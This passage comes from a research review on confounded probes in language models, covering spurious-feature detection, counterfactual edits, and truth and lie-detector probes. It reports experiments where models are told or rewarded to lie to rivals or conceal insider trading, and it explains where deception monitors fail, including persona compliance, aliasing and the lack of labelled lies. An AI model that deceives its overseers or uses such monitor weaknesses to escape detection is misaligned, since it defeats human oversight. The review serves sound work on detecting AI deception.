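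The definition of a shortcut is also too broad. With two classes, let w be the difference between the last layer's weights for them. If w lies in the space spanned by A, then w·s = w·v for every example, so the projection leaves every prediction unchanged. The single direction w therefore satisfies the definition for any such classifier, including one that uses only the bird's features and misclassifies some ducklike landbirds as waterbirds. The penalty on the distance between s and v doesn't favour backgrounds over birds either. ShortcutProbe may find directions that matter to the classifier, but someone would still have to work out what they represent.

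### What else an edit changes

An edit shows reliance on a feature only if it changes nothing else that matters. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 accepted rewrites, and the correct label was unchanged in 49 of 50 comments and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". But if the correct label changes in 10% of the rewrites, a perfect classifier will change its predictions to match and show an average drop of up to 10 points, more than several of the drops that count as reliance. RoBERTa's results are evidence against this explanation for some patterns, because it was given the same rewrites as BERT and hardly reacted. The results for shared words are more doubtful, because GPT-4o may have to replace much of the vocabulary to leave two sentences with at most two words in common, and the classifier could be reacting to the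 odd wording. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK also removes them together, so the measured drop may be partly due to the others.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use a similar procedure to look for influences that language models don't mention in their stated reasoning when they make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each suspected concept, they write one version of an application that emphasises it and another that plays it down or removes it, then count how often the decision differs in each direction. In one case, changing a sentence about religion moved a model's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, in favour of minority religions. Comparing two edited versions is fairer than comparing an edited text with an original, because both have been edited, but each edit can still have its own side effects. A language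 model that checked the edits rejected 42% of the proposed concepts, mostly because it is hard to change one thing at a time.

*RATE* (2024) measures the side effects of edits by having a language model change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and then change it back. If the edits affected nothing else, a second model's scores for the texts should return to their original distribution. They didn't, so the edits must have changed other things as well. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers, bounds the error that imperfect edits cause in methods that use edits to find the directions affected by an unwanted attribute. The estimated directions are off by at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ is the size of the errors that the edits introduce and λ is the strength of the true effect, provided that ρ is no more than half of λ. Careless edits therefore distort the estimates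 most when the confounder's effect is weak.

### Suspects that nobody proposes, and suspects that are innocent

Automated proposals cover more than a short list written by hand. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined a reward model, which scores answers to train a language model. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspicious preferences, including those for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Arcuschin and colleagues found known biases about gender and race, and a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. When they repeated the loan experiment five times, gender bias appeared in every run and a preference for proficient English in four.

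They acknowledge, however, that their procedure can't detect a bias that the language model doesn't propose. An empty result is therefore hard to interpret. In one part of a collection of preferred and rejected answers, none of UNMASK's 95 candidates passed the statistical filters. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this part may contain no superficial signal, or only signals their rules can't express.

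Even a well-run test doesn't show whether the model should use the feature. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding this takes expertise in the subject, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave the decision to the user. In CivilComments, UNMASK's list of spurious patterns included both mentions of race and insults such as "idiot". Removing the patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 46 to 52 points for the race rules and by 67 points for the insult rule. Calling a comment toxic because it mentions Black people is a bias, but insults are close to what the label means.

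## Confounded probes in language models

The overlap between insults and toxicity in online comments depends on who posts the comments. But researchers who train a probe for truth or deception in a language model usually write the training texts themselves, and they can make the label correlate with something else.

A common way to train a deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025, is to place the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the model's representations of the statement. It could learn how the model represents deception, or only which instruction came before. Probes trained on true and false statements could instead learn to detect probable text, because the model usually assigns a higher probability to true statements, or to detect the behavior developers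 trained into the model, which includes telling the truth. For probes meant to detect self-knowledge, such as whether the model's answer will be right, the date of the event asked about can be a confounder, because models often fail on questions about events after their training data ends.

### Crediting the representation only with what it adds

To control for a confounder without naming it, researchers train a second classifier on everything visible in the prompt, or in the prompt and the output. They credit the representation only with the improvement it brings over this baseline. The baseline can also use the date, topic or length of a question if any of these predicts the label.

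Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied the control to factual questions. When a small model can't answer a question correctly, it may refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). Test sets often mix easy questions with questions about events after the training cutoff, so a probe that only detects "2025" would appear to predict whether the model is right. Kazei therefore included, among his 784 questions, 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after the cutoff.

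The probe used the representation at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Kazei compared its accuracy with the best of four baselines, which used the question's words, simple features such as its length and year, its subject area, and his own difficulty category:

| What the probe predicts for Qwen3-1.7B | Gain over the best baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right, all questions | +2.4 |
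| Whether the answer is right, questions before the cutoff | +3.0 |
| Whether the answer is right, obscure questions | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, questions after the cutoff | +9.6 |

The gains for correctness are no larger than the variation between test folds (3 to 6 points). In repeated subsamples, the gain on all questions persisted, but the gains within the two subsets were consistent with zero. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. So in this model, a correctness probe may detect little more than the type of question.

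The gain for refusals is more convincing, but it may arise simply because the probe detects which word the model is about to write. Nearly all refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded to the word "As". A baseline that included the model's probabilities for the next word might remove much of the gain.

Correctness probes sometimes do better than this. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the gain was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model reached 5.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. When Kazei trained the Llama probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label.

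### A rule that only counts steps

A baseline can be much simpler than Kazei's. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied long chains of mathematical reasoning by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To find the step at which an attempt became unrecoverable, they had the model continue from many points in each attempt and looked for the step after which its success rate never again exceeded 10%.

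The failing step tends to come late in an attempt, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The baseline therefore always picked a step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. On 2,289 held-out attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step never beat this baseline in ten training runs. An average of five probes beat it, but only with one of two ways of weighting the training examples. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the baseline in all five runs.

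The representations may still contain the information. Subhnil and colleagues estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 continuations, so the labels are noisy, and for many attempts they stored the representation from slightly too early in the text. But reporting only the probe's accuracy would have been misleading, because counting the steps is enough to achieve much of that accuracy.

The same paper includes a probe that predicts whether the final answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. The improvement was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

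### Adding the output to the baseline

The baseline can also include the model's answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain from a representation H as

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S),

where S combines five sources: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as word probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They train a classifier on each source and then a final classifier on the resulting scores. The version with H receives one extra score, so the two versions otherwise use the same information. As a safeguard, they also check that S does about as well as its best single source, since a badly combined baseline would make H look useful.

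Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In one, the model had to recall the code of an attack technique or a software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it contained an invented code. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Baseline S | Representation alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
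| Recalling codes, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The representation alone was better at detecting invented codes, but it added almost nothing on that task. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the code in the answer already had an AUROC of 0.983. The same codes could appear in both the training and test data, so such a classifier can partly memorise which ones are fake.

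Even the largest gain in the table shrank when the baseline improved. The multiple-choice baseline at first contained only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually also wrote an explanation. Adding its full response to the baseline lowered the gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of what had looked like hidden knowledge was available in the visible text. Removing the generation signals raised the gain even though the combined classifier got worse, which shows that a large gain can simply mean the baseline was weak.

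### What the baseline leaves out

A representation is a function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal baseline with unlimited computing power and access to the same text could predict anything a probe can. A probe's gain over a baseline therefore depends on what that baseline can extract from the text.

Simple baselines can't detect every possible confounder. Suppose a language model tends to answer questions about famous people correctly. A baseline classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't identify someone as famous if their name wasn't in those questions, but the language model's representation may encode that fame. The probe would then outperform the baseline even if it detected only fame, which is a property of the question. The same applies to sarcasm, which is in the text but hard to recognise by counting words.

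Other confounders are internal to the model. A representation may encode the probability the model assigns to a certain continuation, the persona it is simulating, or whether an answer follows instructions. If the baseline has no measure of these variables, comparing the representation with it also attributes their contribution to the representation.

A gain near zero is also ambiguous. If the wording of a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, a probe that detects self-knowledge may add nothing to the baseline. The control shows whether a probe is useful beyond the visible information, but identifying what the probe measures requires examples where the possible explanations make different predictions.

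### Lie detectors and conspiracy theorists

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such examples from role-play. They told three language models to adopt one of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and asked questions on which the persona would be wrong. They also asked each question under the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. After filtering, the dataset contained 8,916 answers, half of them true and half false. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the persona.

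In the original prompts, every false answer follows a persona and every true answer follows the assistant instruction, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. There, the true answer breaks the instruction to play the role, and the model would be less likely to write it than the false one.

They added three tests in which one possible confounder points the wrong way:

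- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model considers a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't say whether the person will express it.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer uses them and the true one uses round brackets.

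The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 means that a probe ranks true and false answers the wrong way round. It shows six of the eight earlier probes, described by their training data:

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
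| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
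| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so most of its apparent success must have come from the difference between prompts. On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5. The exception, in the second-to-last row, ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. A probe that scores near zero may still contain information about truth, but something else outweighs it, in this case probably whether the answer followed the instruction.

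### A probe trained against its confounders

The probe in the last row of the table is a logistic regression, like several of the others, but its training data separate truth from compliance and likelihood. The data cover simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of the examples are plain statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For the questions, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the right and the wrong answer and labelled each by whether it was true. The model assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer it was instructed to give, so the probe could not use likelihood or obedience as a proxy for truth.

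Perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because those confounders had been removed from the training data. The role-play result is better evidence, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. The probe scored 0.98 on role-play with the shared prompt, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier probe, and at least 0.90 on all three language models. But the shared persona prompt also puts truth in conflict with likelihood and compliance, so this test favours a probe trained to ignore those two factors.

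The main weakness is that someone has to name the confounders first. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.17 with the shared persona prompt, so likelihood, persona belief and compliance can't explain its failure. Other confounders probably remain, and the new probe may depend on one that doesn't show up in the role-play data.

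### False alarms on harmless falsehoods

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for false alarms. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play with a motive to lie. None of the test examples involved an attempt to deceive the user, so every alarm was false.

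The role-play probe and the instruction probe both flagged 87% to 100% of examples of sarcasm, counterfactual statements, a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and actors reciting a dishonest line. They flagged fewer than 36% of examples in which the model translated or paraphrased a dishonest line or spoke as an alien. The role-play probe flagged 96% of answers given as a "medieval peasant", while the instruction probe flagged 4%.

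The dishonest lines for recital and translation came from the same source, so their meaning alone can't explain the difference in alarm rates. Dilution might explain part of it, since Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole response and the model sometimes added harmless comments to a translation or paraphrase. The low alarm rate for the alien is weaker evidence that role-play is harmless, because an alien can give a correct answer in an odd style, as it does in one published example when it names Russia as the largest country.

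The two stress tests also differ in which answers they count as lies. If a model plays a medieval character and states a false belief from that period, von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie, while Gupta and colleagues count it as honest. A probe that passes one test on such answers must therefore fail the other. Whether compliance with a persona is a confounder depends on whether the probe's user wants to catch every falsehood or only the attempts to mislead.

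### When two variables always coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a precise account of one way truth probes fail. In its experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. If a truth probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true bit equals the answer the task prescribes in every training example, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. Training a probe for the prescribed answer is then the same calculation and gives the same probe.

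With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for any probe trained on allies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A probe that scores 0.01 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.99 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model's information about the truth has been hidden or lost.

A small example shows what decides the outcome. Let t be the true bit and a the prescribed answer, each written as +1 or −1. Suppose the representation is (t, s·a), where s is the strength with which it encodes the prescribed answer. With allies a = t, so every example is either (1, s) or (−1, −s). Training that penalises large weights chooses weights proportional to (1, s), which gives a score proportional to

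t + s²a.

With allies the score is (1 + s²)t, which always has the correct sign. With rivals it is (1 − s²)t, which has the correct sign if s is below 1 and the wrong sign if s is above 1. The training data yield a unique probe, but its behaviour with rivals depends on which variable the representation encodes more strongly, and the ally conversations don't indicate which variable the researcher meant. This is a simple case of the general result that data alone can't identify a confounder.

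Jayabahu compared probes trained on allies with probes trained on both roles, using the same representations from the final layer. To prevent the probes from simply detecting the next letter, he randomized which letters stood for 0 and 1. Some models had received rewards for lying to rivals, while others were only instructed to.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, trained on allies | AUROC for truth, trained on both |
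|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same value regardless of the truth, so their answers to rivals were wrong about half the time. Their ally-trained probes didn't reverse, even though the training labels coincided just as completely. Perfect aliasing makes it unclear what a probe measures, but it doesn't mean the probe will fail.

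Training on both roles used about twice as many examples and included labelled conversations with rivals. The improvement therefore shows that the truth was still recoverable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the two variables. The probe may also have found only a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe trained on both roles could recover it only in deeper layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but the models in that version lied to rivals much less reliably. Pushing the rewarded Gemma model's representation along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the direction did not control the model's answers.

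### Two perfect probes that disagree

Ordinary validation can't detect this problem, because held-out conversations with allies contain the same coincidence. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of prompts that told it in different ways to deceive rivals. He compared a probe trained on one of these prompts with a probe trained earlier on a reference prompt. Both were right about every held-out ally conversation. On conversations with rivals, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

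Training a new probe for each prompt would have given AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, and a researcher might have concluded that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth. The reference probe's AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. But a fixed probe isn't always the better measure. Probes trained on the stated bit fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit, while new probes reached 1.000.

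Jayabahu recommends several precautions:

- Train truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist. Otherwise, don't take a score below 0.5 as proof that the model has lost the truth.
- When comparing prompts or models, report one fixed probe alongside the retrained ones.
- Vary the output symbol independently of the answer's meaning.
- Report how often the model lies separately for each true value, which would expose a model that always gives the same answer.
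- Choose token positions that match across chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The first recommendation is the hardest to follow because someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no labelled lies from it.

### Predicting the representation instead

When researchers can measure several candidate variables, they can compare them in one model. *Conditional* questions of this kind are standard in regression, and Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, apply the idea to representations. Their *encoding probe* reverses the usual direction and predicts the representation from all the variables together, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the share of its variation that remains unexplained,

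UV = (remaining squared error) / (total squared variation),

then leave out one variable, fit the model again and record how much UV rises. The rise is that variable's contribution beyond all the others.

An encoding probe's results can differ greatly from what ordinary probes suggest. Ordinary probes of wav2vec2, a speech network, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In the encoding probe, however, the speaker's identity accounted for little of the representation, less than either speech sounds or acoustic properties. In another test, grammar contributed even when the encoding probe already included word identity, so the overlap between words and grammatical roles can't fully explain why grammar is decodable.

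For a lie detector, the variables could be truth, instruction, persona, likelihood and compliance. The method needs a measurement of each variable for every example, and data in which the variables differ from one another. If truth and the prescribed answer always coincide, leaving out either one doesn't raise UV, because the other carries the same information. If UV rises only when both are left out, that would suggest aliasing but wouldn't separate their effects.

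The method also needs good measurements, because a crudely measured variable can look less important than it is. Shen and colleagues explained more of the representation with detailed probabilities for each speech sound than with a single label. The method describes the representation as a whole, and truth might account for a tiny share of its variation yet still be exactly what a particular probe uses. Shen and colleagues tested the method on speech networks and the text model BERT, not on probes for truth or deception.

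### Do some probes detect intent?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that probes trained on pairs of instructions capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The training examples also leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so they often don't reveal whether the full statement is true.

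They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and bluffing, and tested the resulting probes on artificial examples of each type. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat a general honesty probe in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained on harmless contrasts, including jokes, role-play and ignorance, formed a separate cluster, which suggests that the deception probes share something beyond being trained with unusual instructions.

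Evidence also comes from more realistic scenarios of strategic deception, including concealing insider trading, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. A probe that responded only to the wording of its training instructions would be unlikely to transfer that well, though these probes could still be detecting deception as a topic.

But the variance result doesn't show whether a probe detects the model's intent or only the instruction it received. If a probe detected only the instruction, changing the instructions would still matter much more than changing the facts. The artificial test examples don't separate the two either, because Natarajan and colleagues produced them by telling the model whether to deceive.

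The failures of Natarajan and colleagues' general honesty probe suggest a confounder. The probe often flagged fiction, and it scored only 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. The model broke its role by answering honestly, so this looks like the compliance problem that von Klinski and colleagues found. A probe trained on pressure to be dishonest raised the MASK score to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose it based on its results on that same benchmark. When they chose a single probe in advance, the average over ten datasets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

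Separating intent from instruction requires models that sometimes disobey instructions to deceive. Jayabahu looked for such cases in his game, but only two of his five test sets contained at least 25 obedient and 25 disobedient answers to rivals. On those two sets, probes trained on instructions separated obedient from disobedient answers with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080. In another control, he inserted responses that stated no value, which left no lie to detect, but the probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. The evidence therefore suggests that these probes detect a situation that calls for deception, but it doesn't yet show that they can distinguish a model that goes along with the deception from one that refuses.
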